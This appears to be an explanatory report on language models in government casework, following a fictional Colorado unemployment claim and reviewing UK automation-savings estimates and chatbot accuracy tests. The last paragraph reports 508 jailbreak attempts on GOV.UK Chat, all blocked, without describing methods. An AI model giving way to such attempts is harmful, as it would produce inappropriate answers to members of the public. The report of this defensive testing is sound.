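# Automating Government Services with Language Models

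## How a government office handles a case, and where a language model can help

Governments decide millions of individual cases, such as passport applications, tax returns, and claims for disability pay or food assistance. In the United States, agencies decide more cases each year than all the federal courts combined, as Magesh, Martin and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026). Most of the work is reading and writing. Staff go through forms and letters, ask for whatever is missing, look up the rule and write back with an answer. Many agencies are now trying language models on this work. A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that can read, summarise, draft and answer questions.

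Caseworkers in an agency or a nonprofit handle people's cases or help them with applications. An adjudicator is the official who decides whether a claim meets the legal rules.

Unemployment insurance is a good example because its cases go through every stage. It pays a temporary income to people who lost a job through no fault of their own, and each American state runs its own scheme within federal rules. Magesh and colleagues describe the process in Colorado, where they built a drafting tool with the state's Department of Labor and Employment (CDLE) and tested it in a randomised trial.

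### Rule-based software and language models

Offices used software on cases long before language models existed. In the older, rule-based kind, a programmer writes down conditions in advance and the program applies them the same way every time. The *Unemployment Questionnaire Guide* from Iowa's Department of Administrative Services describes one such form for employers. Each answer determines the next question, so an employer who reports that a worker quit over job dissatisfaction gets very different questions from one who reports a firing for insubordination. If the form goes wrong, a programmer can find and correct the faulty condition, but by then it may have affected every case that met it. Such software can't do much with a paragraph in someone's own words, because nobody can list in advance everything a person might write.

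A language model works without such a list. It produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece as a likely continuation of what came before, based on patterns in the text it learned from. This lets it handle a badly spelled paragraph about a forklift and connect "brakes" with workplace safety. Likely text is often true, but the process doesn't guarantee it. A model's typical failure is to produce false details, such as a date that appears nowhere in the file or a section of law that doesn't exist, in the same fluent official prose as a correct answer. Rewording a question can also change the answer.

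*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes chatbots that match a question to a prewritten answer from chatbots that generate a new one, which leave the agency with less control over what the public reads. Both kinds can sit behind the same chat window.

### The application and the identity check

Teresa Vigil is fictional, but her case follows Colorado's actual steps and rules. She drove a forklift in a cold-storage warehouse in Pueblo for three years and quit on 6 March 2026, after its brakes failed twice. Three days later, she applied online for unemployment benefits. She gave her reason for leaving as "quit, always short staffed at night and it wasnt safe anymore" and didn't mention the brakes.

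Her account, employer, dates and pay become a claim in the department's system. The adjudicator must decide whether she earned enough in the qualifying period and whether she left through no fault of her own. Rule-based software is the right tool for the earnings question, which is arithmetic. A wrong figure can still do harm. According to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), even slightly misreported income can push people out of programmes they qualify for. Vigil has her payslips and could spot a wrong wage total, but nobody at this point would notice the missing brakes.

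A language model could help her fill in the form. If she typed "it wasnt safe", it could prompt her to say what was unsafe while she is still at the screen. Magesh and colleagues suggest this use because much of the delay in unemployment claims comes from going back later for missing information. Axios reports that New Hampshire officials are working with Google's Gemini model on how applicants submit information at the start of a claim. The danger is that the model supplies the answer itself. If it changes her sentence to "defective equipment" and she clicks through, the file will contain a statement that appears to be hers but that she never made.

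Next she has to submit details that prove who she is, and the claim either moves on or stops. A CDLE presentation for claimants lists failure to verify identity among the common mistakes that delay payment. An honest applicant who fails the check will notice that no payment has come, but she may not know why. If an impostor passes, the real person may hear nothing for months. A language model could help a little here by explaining in plain words which document is missing, but matching documents to a person is a job for other software.

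### The employer's reply and the questions to both sides

The department notifies the warehouse and automatically sends it a standard form. The *Deputy's decision* section of the Colorado Revised Statutes ("deputy" means the adjudicator) gives an employer seven calendar days to respond, and longer only for good cause. The warehouse replies that Vigil resigned because she disliked the schedule. It attaches eleven pages of shift records, with a maintenance log on page nine.

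A model could read the attachments, summarise both accounts and list the points on which they differ, saving the adjudicator half an hour of tedious reading. But if the summary leaves out page nine, where the log records a brake complaint, the employer's version will look uncontested. An omission like this is harder to catch than a false statement because the summary contains no claim to check. Vigil hasn't seen the summary, and the adjudicator would have to open the attachment to notice what is missing.

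When the claimant's and employer's accounts conflict or contain too few facts, the adjudicator uses them to write a questionnaire for the claimant, the employer or both. Magesh and colleagues observed Colorado's adjudicators and found this one of the more tedious parts of the job. Many adjudicators had built their own banks of questions, for instance in Excel, from which they copied a suitable one into the case system and edited it to fit. New staff took a long time to learn which questions to ask. The exchange can last weeks, and a poor question means another round of letters while Vigil has no wage. She can also lose the claim because nobody asked a question that mattered, and the file won't show that it was missed.

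The Colorado tool uses two models at this stage. The first reads the claim and suggests topics for follow-up. The adjudicator picks from these topics and can add instructions. The second model drafts the questions, which the adjudicator edits, deletes or adds to. For Vigil's claim, the first model might suggest "what the claimant means by unsafe" and "whether she told a supervisor". The adjudicator selects both and types "ask for dates", then cuts a drafted question about her commute. Vigil answers that the brakes failed on 24 February and again on 3 March, and that she texted her supervisor both times. The warehouse answers that a mechanic serviced the forklift in January and that other drivers still use it.

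### The rules, the decision and the letter

The adjudicator now has to apply the law. Colorado's code on labour and employment runs to nearly 400,000 words, but Vigil's claim depends on a few sentences. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal database, a worker who leaves because of hazardous conditions receives a full award. The state must consider, among other things, the safety measures and the condition of the equipment. Conditions don't count as hazardous if they are much the same as those of people doing similar work for similar employers. A worker who quits because she is dissatisfied with conditions normal in the trade loses the benefits based on that job, to the extent federal law allows. If it was her most recent job, she must also wait ten weeks for any other benefits.

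So Vigil's claim will probably succeed if it rests on failed brakes and fail if it rests on ordinary short-staffing. If the adjudicator wrongly denies it, she will notice the denial but may not know that someone misapplied a rule. If the adjudicator wrongly approves it, she has no reason to complain, and only the employer or an auditor is likely to raise the error.

Language models are well suited to finding the rule, provided they don't work from memory. A model that answers from its training alone may reproduce another state's rule, or a paragraph that Colorado has since repealed. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software finds the relevant official text and gives it to the model to base its answer on. For Vigil, a search of the current statute would bring back the paragraph on hazardous conditions, and the model would explain it with the wording attached for the adjudicator to check.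 But the rule on dissatisfaction is in a separate subsection several pages later, and if the search misses it, the model can write an accurate, well-cited explanation that leaves that rule out. No search will settle whether unreliable brakes are normal in cold-storage warehouses in Pueblo, because that takes evidence and then judgement.

The Colorado Revised Statutes require the decision to contain findings of fact, conclusions of law and an order, and both sides receive a copy. A model could draft the letter from the adjudicator's notes, recommend the outcome, or decide the case with no adjudicator involved. These uses are very different, even if the letters look identical. An adjudicator who has already weighed the texts and the log can check a draft against her own reasoning. If she instead signs a letter that the model wrote before she weighed the evidence, it may give plausible reasons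 that no official considered.

Vigil can at least read the letter. If it contains the sentence "The claimant did not report the defect", she can see the mistake and produce her texts. She has no chance to notice and correct an error in an internal summary unless it appears in the stated findings.

### Appeal and audit

Suppose the department denies the claim on 2 April. Under the appeal rules that Counsel Stack publishes, Vigil has twenty calendar days to appeal before the decision becomes final, unless she has good cause for filing late. She can see the records she needs, present evidence at a hearing and question witnesses. The hearing officer then issues a new decision, which either side can appeal to the state's Industrial Claim Appeals Office. An appeal can correct nearly any of the errors above, but only if the claimant understands the letter, meets the deadline and can live without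 the money in the meantime.

Here a model could organise the file for the hearing or summarise the recording. Ho and colleagues describe a more ambitious use planned in Nevada, where a tool developed with Google would analyse hearing transcripts and documents and recommend a decision for a human referee to review. A bad summary would matter more for Vigil at this stage than at the first, because the hearing exists partly to catch what the first reading missed.

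The last check comes from auditors. Ho and colleagues explain that each quarter the US Department of Labor's quality programme draws a random sample of 60 to 100 eligibility decisions from each state. Auditors use the decision letter and case file to score each decision out of 100, taking off points for inadequate fact-gathering, misapplied law or thin reasoning. A score below 95 fails, and the results provide a measure of the state's performance. The audit can reveal that an office regularly forgets to ask about safety complaints, but it will almost never reach Vigil because the sample is so small. Magesh and colleagues count more than 3.3 million job-separation issues in Colorado's records from claims filed since January 2022. A model could do some of this checking earlier by looking for gaps in every draft decision before it goes out, although it may miss gaps or flag sound decisions.

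### Assistance, automation, agents and human review

Assistance means that a model prepares work that a person then checks, changes or decides on, like the drafted questions about Vigil's brakes. Automation means that a system completes a step with no person acting on the individual case, as with the form that went to her employer, which needed no language model. A 2012 federal handbook, which Ho and colleagues quote, accepted automated decisions on some limited issues if the facts "lead to only one conclusion". A layoff that the employer doesn't dispute might meet that standard, but Vigil's claim plainly doesn't.

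In *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) rank the possible uses of AI on an unemployment claim by how much each is likely to influence the outcome. Turning scanned pages into text and summarising documents rank near the low end, preliminary decisions rank near the high end, and full automation comes last. They argue that safeguards should increase with that influence, which seems right as a general guide but is less reliable for a single case. For example, the summary that left out page nine could have decided Vigil's claim, even though summarising ranks near the low end.

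An agent is a language model that carries out several steps with software tools, such as opening files and updating records. An agent handling this claim might open the warehouse's attachments, compare the log with Vigil's dates, send the questionnaires, file the replies and pass the adjudicator a finished case. The US tax agency, the IRS, is piloting a similar agent for suspected fraud, as Bracken reports in *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (2026). Officials want the agent to review a taxpayer's response, summarise it, build the case and hand it to an employee for the decision. Because the employee starts from a file that the agent put together, an early misreading can affect everything after it.

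Agencies therefore put weight on human review, in which a person checks the model's output and can change or reject it before it takes effect. The reviewer needs the authority to disagree, enough time, and the case documents. People tend to rely too heavily on automated recommendations, which is called automation bias, and a backlog makes it worse. A former deputy director at the Department of Labor, whom Ho and colleagues cite, worried about staff who "just have to check a box" under a robot's recommendation. A reviewer who sees only a recommended denial and a summary of Vigil's claim has little chance of finding the error, because the reviewer would need to open her reply to see that she texted her supervisor twice.

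## Estimates of how much administrative work could be automated

Several research groups have tried to estimate how much of the labour AI could take over in the millions of cases like Vigil's. The most detailed estimates cover the UK. In these desk studies, researchers listed tasks, judged which ones AI could help with, and multiplied the result by a number of transactions, hours or salaries. The judgement is often an exposure score, which is a researcher's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how much of a task AI could support. Researchers can assign these scores without testing a model on a real case.

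### Counting the UK government's transactions

Straub, Hashem and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, set out to count government transactions in *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (2024). A transaction is one exchange between a person and a government service, such as a passport application. The government publishes no official list of its services, so they used an unofficial list that civil servants maintain, which gave them 377 services from 57 central government bodies.

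For 118 of these services they found recorded transaction numbers, mostly from a public dashboard that the government ran until 2017. They estimated the numbers for the other 259 with a statistical model based on the type of service and the number of visits to its web page. These estimates make up only a small part of the total, since recorded figures account for 866 million of the roughly 965 million transactions a year. The age of the records is probably a bigger problem than the modelling.

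Transactions are also spread very unevenly across services. One service, which lets anyone check whether a vehicle is taxed, accounts for more than 600 million transactions, partly because number-plate cameras and insurers query it automatically. Officials don't have to read anything to answer the camera queries. The median service handles about 44,000 transactions a year.

Straub and colleagues then excluded services that only provide information, along with some they couldn't classify or open. The remaining 201 services require a decision. Together they handle 143 million transactions a year, about 15% of the total.

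To score a service, a researcher read its web page and guidance, followed the application as a member of the public would, and inferred what officials must do to process it. The researcher then described that work using tasks from a standard international list of 193, with about seven per service on average. A task counts as routine if someone could write it down as explicit rules. The score is the number of routine tasks minus the number of non-routine ones, divided by the total and rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which makes it equal to the share of tasks that are routine. A licence renewal with eight tasks, seven of them routine, would score 0.875.

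Following earlier labour-market research, the team treated a score of 0.75 or more as highly automatable. Of the 201 services, 149 met this threshold, including every service run by the two driving agencies. These 149 services handle 84% of the 143 million transactions. The topics with the lowest scores were benefits, childcare and national security, and appeals against immigration decisions were among the least automatable services.

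About 120 million of the 143 million transactions (84%) are highly automatable, or roughly an eighth of the original 965 million. Saving one minute on each of the 143 million would free about 2.4 million hours, or about 1,400 person-years at the paper's figure of roughly 1,700 working hours in a full-time year. The paper's headline figure is 1,200 because its calculation applies the saving only to the 120 million highly automatable transactions, although the abstract describes it as a saving on all 143 million. Either figure is around 0.3% of the half a million people in the civil service. The one-minute saving is an illustrative assumption that nobody measured, and a ten-minute saving would free ten times as much time.

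The 84% is the share of the work that follows rules, which older software is good at, rather than the share that a language model could do. Among the most common tasks were recording information, verifying it and filing documents, each of which appeared in more than 100 services. Straub and colleagues say they don't know how much of this is already automated. They also gave every task the same weight, so filing a form counts as much as judging whether its contents are true. They counted only transactions that start something new. Their data include about 444,000 new claims a year for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, but none of the work on almost 1.4 million existing claims.

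In a separate, much smaller exercise, the researchers graded how far generative AI could help staff deliver 20 services with relatively few routine tasks. Fourteen had medium potential and five had low potential. Only one, which lets landlords register for an exemption from energy-efficiency rules, had high potential. Twenty services are too few for a reliable total, but the exercise shows that a measure of routine work can miss tasks that suit a language model, such as interpreting a letter.

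### Estimates from time diaries and job advertisements

*Mapping the potential* (Onslow, Poletaev and colleagues, 2025), a later project from the same institute, estimated that AI could support about 41% of public-sector working time. It used a pilot survey by the Office for National Statistics (ONS), in which public-sector workers kept diaries of what they did on days they worked, and matched those activities to what generative AI could do. According to *Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work* (Werner, 2025), the researchers scored 91 activities from 0 to 1, considering their complexity, how much they depended on dealing with people and how much an error would matter. They then combined the scores with the diaries to produce the estimate. The figure was 49% in education and 33% in healthcare. For frontline workers it was 38%, against 46% for everyone else.

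The amount of work AI could support differs from the amount of time it would save. The UK government's press release *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks* (2025) states that teachers spend nearly 100 minutes a day planning lessons and that AI could support up to 75% of this, or up to about 75 minutes. If the model made that work a fifth faster, the teacher would save about 15 minutes. The press release also gives the 41% as a share of tasks, although Onslow and colleagues measured time. Its claim that AI could "cut" the effort civil servants spend on emails by over 70% presents an estimate of what AI could help with as an estimate of what it would save.

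Job advertisements offer more detail about individual posts. For *Beyond Automation*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2025) collected 193,497 civil service vacancies from January 2019 to December 2024. They extracted about 1.5 million tasks from the advertisements, roughly eight per job, had a language model score each task for exposure, and combined the scores to rate whole jobs. Most of the team worked at the Government Digital Service, which builds and promotes digital services across government.

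More than 60% of the jobs had medium exposure to automation and 20% had low exposure. About 18% scored so high that the team considered full automation possible. Administrative support and records management were among the most exposed kinds of work, but so were data analysis and policy development, which mostly belong to higher grades. Jobs with similar titles often differed a good deal in exposure, so one percentage is unlikely to fit everyone called a caseworker.

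For jobs that AI could only partly do, the team had a second language model redesign the work, replacing the automatable tasks with others. About a quarter of the new tasks were strategic leadership. The team valued the productivity gains from redesign at £5.2 billion and the cost reductions in highly exposed jobs at £1.1 billion. The £5.2 billion represents better use of staff time, which has value only if the department needs the extra work, and it is unclear how much more strategic leadership the civil service can use.

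The sample also under-represents the offices that handle most cases. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, employs 16% of civil servants but supplied only 3% of the advertisements. Junior grades are under-represented too, and the median salary in the sample is £42,776, compared with £33,980 across the civil service. Advertisements may also leave out time-consuming routine tasks, such as chasing missing documents.

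### The Tony Blair Institute's estimate

The Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024) gave the largest estimate of savings among these studies. The institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, estimated that AI could partly automate more than 40% of public-sector tasks. This figure is not comparable to the Turing researchers' 41%, because the institute counted tasks and included sensors and advanced robots as well as language models. It also estimated that AI could save a fifth of total working time, which is about half the share of tasks affected, even on optimistic assumptions.

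The institute then left out teachers in shortage subjects, doctors, nurses, care workers and others whose saved time would reduce unpaid overtime. This lowered the saving from a fifth of working time to a sixth. The institute valued this at £41 billion, about a sixth of the £240 billion public-sector wage bill, or £37 billion after running costs of about £4 billion a year. To turn this into a cash saving, the government would have to reduce the workforce by about a million people.

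The institute used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, to judge which tasks AI could take on. Critics objected that a model's rating of what AI can do is not evidence that AI can do it. The model has not tried the task, and its answer reflects what people have written about AI and jobs. Asking it thousands of times adds no observations of anyone doing the work. The same objection applies to the job-advertisement study. In *Workers' exposure to AI*, a brief, the International Labour Organization lists AI models among the ways researchers now rate tasks, alongside expert judgement and patent data, and cautions that exposure measures have conceptual limits beyond their differences in method.

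Using a language model to rate tasks is practical because no panel of people is going to rate 1.5 million of them, and a model can at least apply the same instructions to every task. The resulting estimates may be good enough for deciding where to run a trial, but they are a poor basis for a budget.

### What makes a task suitable

Taken together, these studies and the steps of Vigil's claim suggest five features that make a task suitable for a language model.

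High volume matters because an office has to build, test and maintain a tool whether it handles a thousand cases or a million. The median service handles 44,000 transactions a year, so many services may be too small to justify their own tool. Straub and colleagues also found that services come and go quickly, for example after Brexit and the pandemic, and they recommend automating procedures that many services share. This turnover suggests that stable rules matter too, because a tool tested against old rules may give wrong answers that sound confident.

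It also helps if the task starts and ends with text. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) analysed 200,000 anonymised conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that the most common and successful kinds of help involved creating, processing and communicating information. The users came from the general public, so the finding provides little evidence about benefits law, but it fits the high scores for email and document drafting in the time-diary study.

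Quick checking is at least as important, and most of the estimates don't account for it. An adjudicator can read five drafted questions in a minute and delete a silly one. Checking a summary of attachments like the warehouse's takes her far longer. Errors should also be reversible. A letter sent to the wrong team comes back a few days late, but someone whose payment is wrongly stopped can lose their home before an appeal is heard. Onslow and colleagues urge particular care with decisions that affect a person's liberty or wellbeing.

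The table ranks common tasks by these features, with the most suitable at the top. The ranking is the author's inference, and no study has tested it.

| Task | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting incoming letters and emails | Very high volume; staff soon notice and redirect a misplaced letter | An urgent letter can wait in the wrong queue |
| Drafting replies to routine enquiries | Text in and out; staff can compare the draft with standard wording | Unusual enquiries can look routine |
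| Drafting follow-up questions to applicants | Quick to read and edit | A missing question is hard to notice |
| Finding and explaining a rule for staff | The official text can sit beside the answer | Rules change, and a search can miss an exception |
| Summarising a case file | Saves a lot of reading | Proper checking means reading the file |
| Answering the public directly | Very high volume | Nobody checks the answer before the person acts on it |
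| Recommending a decision on a claim | Works from documents already on file | Checking means redoing most of the work; errors cost people money |
| Deciding a disputed claim or an appeal | Very little | Needs judgement about evidence; errors are hard to undo |

The order can vary by office. Summarizing ranks higher where an agency keeps short, tidy files, because the summaries are easy to check. Drafting replies ranks lower where the standard wording is out of date. Calculating earnings or a deadline isn't in the table because ordinary software does it better.

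### Why an exposure score is not a saving

An exposure score is a judgement about capability, and researchers define exposure differently. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) counts an activity only if a language model would save at least 25% of the time compared with existing tools. The Turing team's time-diary scores have no such threshold, so a score of 40% in one study isn't comparable with 40% in the other.

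Most of the scores also leave out the time it takes to check the output. Suppose an official needs 20 minutes to write a letter. With a model, she spends two minutes giving instructions and eight minutes checking the draft against the file, and she has to discard one draft in ten and write the letter herself. Her average is then 12 minutes, a saving of 40%. If the file is long and checking takes 16 minutes, her average is 20 minutes and she saves no time. A researcher scoring the task "write decision letter" would give both letters the same score.

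Exceptions cause a similar problem. The imaginary licence renewal scored 0.875 because seven of its eight tasks were routine. If the eighth is deciding whether an applicant's medical condition makes driving unsafe, the application still has to wait for a person, and automating the other seven tasks may not get the applicant a licence any sooner. The law may also require an official to make the decision or give reasons for it, however well a model performs.

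The scores can be checked against workers' own reports. According to *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), users of generative AI in administrative occupations reported working about 1.9% fewer hours because of it, and those in professional occupations about 2.8% fewer. In a normal British full-time week, 1.9% is about 40 minutes. Occupations with higher exposure reported larger savings, so the scores seem to rank occupations roughly correctly, but they are a poor guide to the size of the saving. The comparison is imperfect because the savings are self-reported and come from workers across the economy. Hours worked also miss some productivity gains, since someone who finishes a case early and opens the next one gets more done without working fewer hours.

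The scores can be too low as well as too high. The Tony Blair Institute based its main estimate on what AI could do in mid-2024, and Straub and colleagues graded generative AI in the same year. Models have improved a great deal since. In 2023 it was reasonable to give a low score to any job that involved opening several programs, comparing long documents and updating a record, because a chatbot could do only parts of it. Agents can now do this kind of work from start to finish, at least where they can access an office's old computer systems. The older scores are most likely to be too low for assembling case files, comparing evidence, reading poor scans and analysing data.

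Better models make much less difference to tasks that scored low for reasons other than the models' ability. An interview with a frightened claimant may need a person because the claimant wants one, and a decision to detain someone needs an official who can be held accountable for it. To allow for progress, the institute assumed that AI would save a further 1% of staff time each year. It calculated that net savings would then reach 1.9% of GDP by 2050, compared with nearly 1.3% with 2024 capabilities.

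### The £45 billion figure

British ministers have repeatedly cited savings of £45 billion a year. The number comes from the UK government's *State of digital government review* (2025), which puts the "unrealised savings and productivity benefits" of fully digitising public services at over £45 billion a year, or 4–7% of public spending. It has three parts:

- £36 billion from simplifying and automating work
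- £4 billion from moving services to cheaper online channels
- £6 billion from reducing fraud and error

These add up to £46 billion, which presumably explains the word "over" in the review. Only some of this involves language models. The total also includes rule-based fraud checks and online forms that replace paper ones.

The minister for AI and digital government, Feryal Clark, explained the calculation in a note to the House of Commons science committee. According to Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*, the government scaled up an internal analysis by its Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) to the whole public sector. The £36 billion is the low end of a range that reaches £72 billion, which probably explains the "4–7%". The total is £46 billion with the low figure and £82 billion with the high one. If these are 4% and 7% of public spending,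 both imply spending of a little under £1.2 trillion. The savings have no target date. Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, told the committee that the method was "perfectly good" but that the result was "a guess".

Scaling an estimate up to the whole public sector is the least reliable step. According to Clark's note, the original analysis covered central government, the NHS and the police, but a ministerial answer in the UK Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025) mentions only the civil service. The difference matters because civil servants make up only about a tenth of the public-sector workforce, and most of the rest, such as nurses and teaching assistants, do very different work. The time-diary study found far less scope for AI in healthcare than in education, so a percentage from one part of the public sector may not hold in another.

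Another Tony Blair Institute report, *Governing in the Age of AI*, gives a saving of £40 billion a year. According to Connected by Data's *Saving money with AI in the UK public sector* (2025), *Governing in the Age of AI* apparently started with £176 billion of spending on public-sector staff, applied an estimate by the CDDO to get £58 billion, about a third, and then subtracted development costs. If so, both this figure and the government's draw on work by the same government office, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears.

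It is also unclear how much of the £45 billion would be cash savings. According to the April 2025 answer, a "sizable proportion" of it was cashable. The following month, Baroness Jones (2025), in another answer titled *Electronic Government*, said the estimate combined cash savings with other benefits. She gave no breakdown by department and said the estimate's purpose was "to highlight the value at stake". The June 2025 Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets, left the figure out. Asked why, Darren Jones (2025) answered for the Treasury in *Public Sector* that it was a long-term estimate. Departments instead had to find savings of at least 5% by 2028–29.

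Checking the figure against real spending would be difficult. The Public Accounts Committee's *Government services* (2025) found that departments' cost systems are high-level and built to control overall spending. If a department doesn't know what it costs to handle a claim today, it can't show that AI made it cheaper. In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, called for more robust evidence for claims about AI and public-sector productivity (Markson, 2026, *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*). The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Rewiring the state* (2026) a month later. A summary of the report lists hype as one of four barriers to digital reform and includes the "unsupported" £45 billion claims under it.

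The government had promised in April 2025 to publish a more detailed methodology. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was responsible for this, and the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, has since decided to break up the department, according to *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (Trendall, 2026).

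## How accurately chatbots answer questions about government services

The savings estimates assume that a language model can do the work well enough. Researchers and agencies have tested this directly for one task, answering the public's questions about government services. Mistakes in these answers can do harm before any official sees them. If a chatbot tells Vigil she has thirty days to appeal when she has only twenty, she can lose her claim without the department learning she asked.

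Some researchers test a model alone, while others test a whole service, including the search for official text, the agency's instructions to the model and the filters on its output. The results can differ a lot because a service's answers also depend on what the search finds.

### Tests of models alone

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring method, that researchers use to compare models. The best-known benchmarks are poorly suited to government offices. MMLU, for example, covers 57 subjects, including philosophy, mathematics and US history. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues argue in *MÖVE* (2026) that translating it into German doesn't make it relevant to a German official. They work for Bundesdruckerei, the state-owned company that makes Germany's passports. In their experience, German public bodies often choose a model because of press coverage, or because they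 assume that a German company's model must write better German.

Their own benchmark, published in June 2026, compares 39 models on ten German-language datasets. The models had to summarise documents, answer questions and pick out the main topics of a text. The team also assessed how often the models made things up, how much energy they used, how well they fitted German constitutional values, and how open their makers were. Some of the datasets are private, because a model trained on the test questions may simply repeat the answers.

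Free text is hard to score, so Dalerci and colleagues combined three methods. The oldest counts the words that an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "You must appeal within twenty days", the answer "You must appeal within thirty days" shares five of its six words and scores well, although it could cause someone to lose her case. The correct answer "The deadline is 20 days" shares only one word and scores badly. A newer method compares numerical representations of meaning, which helps with the correct paraphrase but may still miss the wrong number. In the third, another language model judges the answer. It can detect the wrong number, but earlier research found that such judges give higher scores to longer answers and to answers that resemble their own. The team therefore also checked how consistent its judges were and how often they agreed with each other.

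The best models differed from task to task, and a model's size was a poor guide to its quality. An office that wants a chatbot for the public therefore can't assume that a model known for summarising well will also answer questions well. The comparison also tested only the models, so it doesn't show how well any of them would work with a particular agency's search system and instructions.

Amsterdam's city government asked its own staff what they wanted from a model. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting framework, Grip on LLMs, which covers more than 30 models in Dutch. Of the seven city experts who filled in a questionnaire, six gave the top mark to inclusion, which they understood as consistent treatment of people whatever their gender, religion or origin, and five gave it to factuality. In the discussion that followed, they said they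 could accept a model that fails to answer, as long as it is open about the limits of its knowledge. The team therefore scored this kind of honesty separately from factuality.

Models that scored high on factuality didn't necessarily score high on honesty. For example, one model might answer all of 100 questions and get 85 right, while a more cautious one answers 80, gets 78 right and responds that it can't answer the other 20. The first model gives more correct answers, but it also gives 15 wrong ones, compared with two from the cautious model. The cautious model is probably safer for someone asking about a deadline, provided she can then reach a person who knows the answer.

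Samson and colleagues also found that better answers consistently came with higher energy use and cost, while social bias was largely unrelated to either. Their factuality scores come from Dutch versions of two general tests, MMLU and ARC, with 100 selected questions from each. These scores don't measure whether a model can correctly say who qualifies for a parking permit in Amsterdam. The experts were interested in a test of retrieval from the city's documents, but the first version of the framework doesn't include one. The overview includes GPT-4o and GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models, so the rankings will quickly become outdated.

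The team interviewed 18 people involved in choosing models for the city, and even the technical staff struggled to interpret raw benchmark scores. Some said they would just pick the highest number. The published overview therefore rates factuality and honesty from 1 to 5, which discourages people from choosing a model because of a trivial difference. But a coarse rating can also hide important differences. A model that is right 98% of the time makes less than half as many mistakes as one that is right 95% of the time, and both might get the same rating.

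CitizenQuery-UK is closer to what people ask a government. Dalerci and colleagues describe it as a set of 22,000 queries about policies and services, with machine-generated responses for evaluation. Generating the responses makes such a large set practical, but if nobody checks them against the current rules, a model's correct answer could be scored as wrong.

In a much smaller test, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to several leading consumer chatbots every day for ten weeks, which revealed problems that a single round would miss. Its staff scored the answers to 22 of the questions on accuracy, openness about sources, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation around the more sensitive topics, which included voter ID and asylum support.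 But some presented outdated rules as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere, so a parent in Scotland could get a correct, well-sourced account of England's rules.

Twenty-two questions are far too few to estimate chatbots' error rate on government services in general. Repeating the questions daily is still useful, because a chatbot that answers correctly in an agency's test may later give a user the wrong answer.

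### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK is the British government's main website, and GOV.UK Chat is an assistant that answers questions using only the guidance published there. The Government Digital Service built it, ran two public pilots, and described them in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version. In the second, 641 iPhone users asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in a test version of the GOV.UK app. These people asked their own questions, which is a big advantage over a benchmark.

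Subject experts and automated tools checked the answers, which counted as accurate only if they met all the standards for published GOV.UK content. Accuracy on this measure rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. GDS attributes the rise to its data scientists' work and better underlying models. The latest version of the chatbot uses Anthropic's Claude.

The standard is strict, and many of the answers that failed covered only part of the question. If a parent asks whether she can get free childcare and how to apply, an answer that explains the application but leaves out eligibility would fail, and so would one that gives the wrong income limit. The omission might mean she has to search again, while the wrong limit might stop her from applying at all. GDS doesn't break down the remaining 10% by seriousness, so nobody outside GDS can tell how many of those answers were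 dangerous rather than just incomplete.

GDS also doesn't say how many answers the 90% is based on, or whether the questions stayed the same as accuracy rose. In the app pilot, its staff reviewed answers to 1,338 in-scope questions. If the 90% comes from that review, random sampling error would be less than two percentage points either way. The definition of "accurate" and the choice of users probably affect the figure more. Few of the people who sign up to test a government app are likely to struggle with English or lack a smartphone.

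In GOV.UK Chat's web pilot, some people got no answer because the chatbot couldn't interpret their question with confidence. The Government Digital Service (GDS) then let it ask a clarifying question first, and it now answers 88% of in-scope questions. This rate depends on what GDS counts as in scope. The chatbot has no access to personal records, for example, so it can't tell people why their payment is late.

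As a rough estimate from the two rates, the chatbot answers 880 of every 1,000 in-scope questions. About 790 of those answers (90%) are accurate, and about 90 are inaccurate or incomplete. The other 120 questions get no answer. This estimate assumes that both rates apply to the same questions and that the 90% refers only to answers the chatbot gave. GDS reports the rates but doesn't combine them.

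A higher answer rate isn't always an improvement, because the 120 questions that the chatbot leaves unanswered in this calculation are probably harder or vaguer than the rest. If it answered all of them and got 60% right, a figure chosen for illustration, it would give 72 more correct answers but also 48 more wrong ones.

| For 1,000 in-scope questions | Accurate | Inaccurate or incomplete | No answer |
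|---|---|---|---|
| At the published rates | 792 | 88 | 120 |
| If it also answered the remaining 120, with 60% accuracy | 864 | 136 | 0 |

Another 72 people would get a good answer, and another 48 would get a bad one. That tradeoff seems fine for questions about office opening hours but reckless for questions about visa deadlines.

An answer takes 10.7 seconds on average. GDS put accuracy first, and this year's most powerful models were slower than the previous versions. In a study with 144 people, satisfaction rose when the team simulated faster answers. GDS could show the beginning of an answer while the model is still writing the rest. Users liked this, but GDS would have to redesign some of its safety checks. This is a serious drawback, because users could read a sentence before a check blocked it.

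Over both pilots, GDS counted 508 jailbreak attempts, in which users tried to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate or harmful response, and reports that its safeguards stopped them all. This is a good result, although the count may leave out attempts that nobody recognised.

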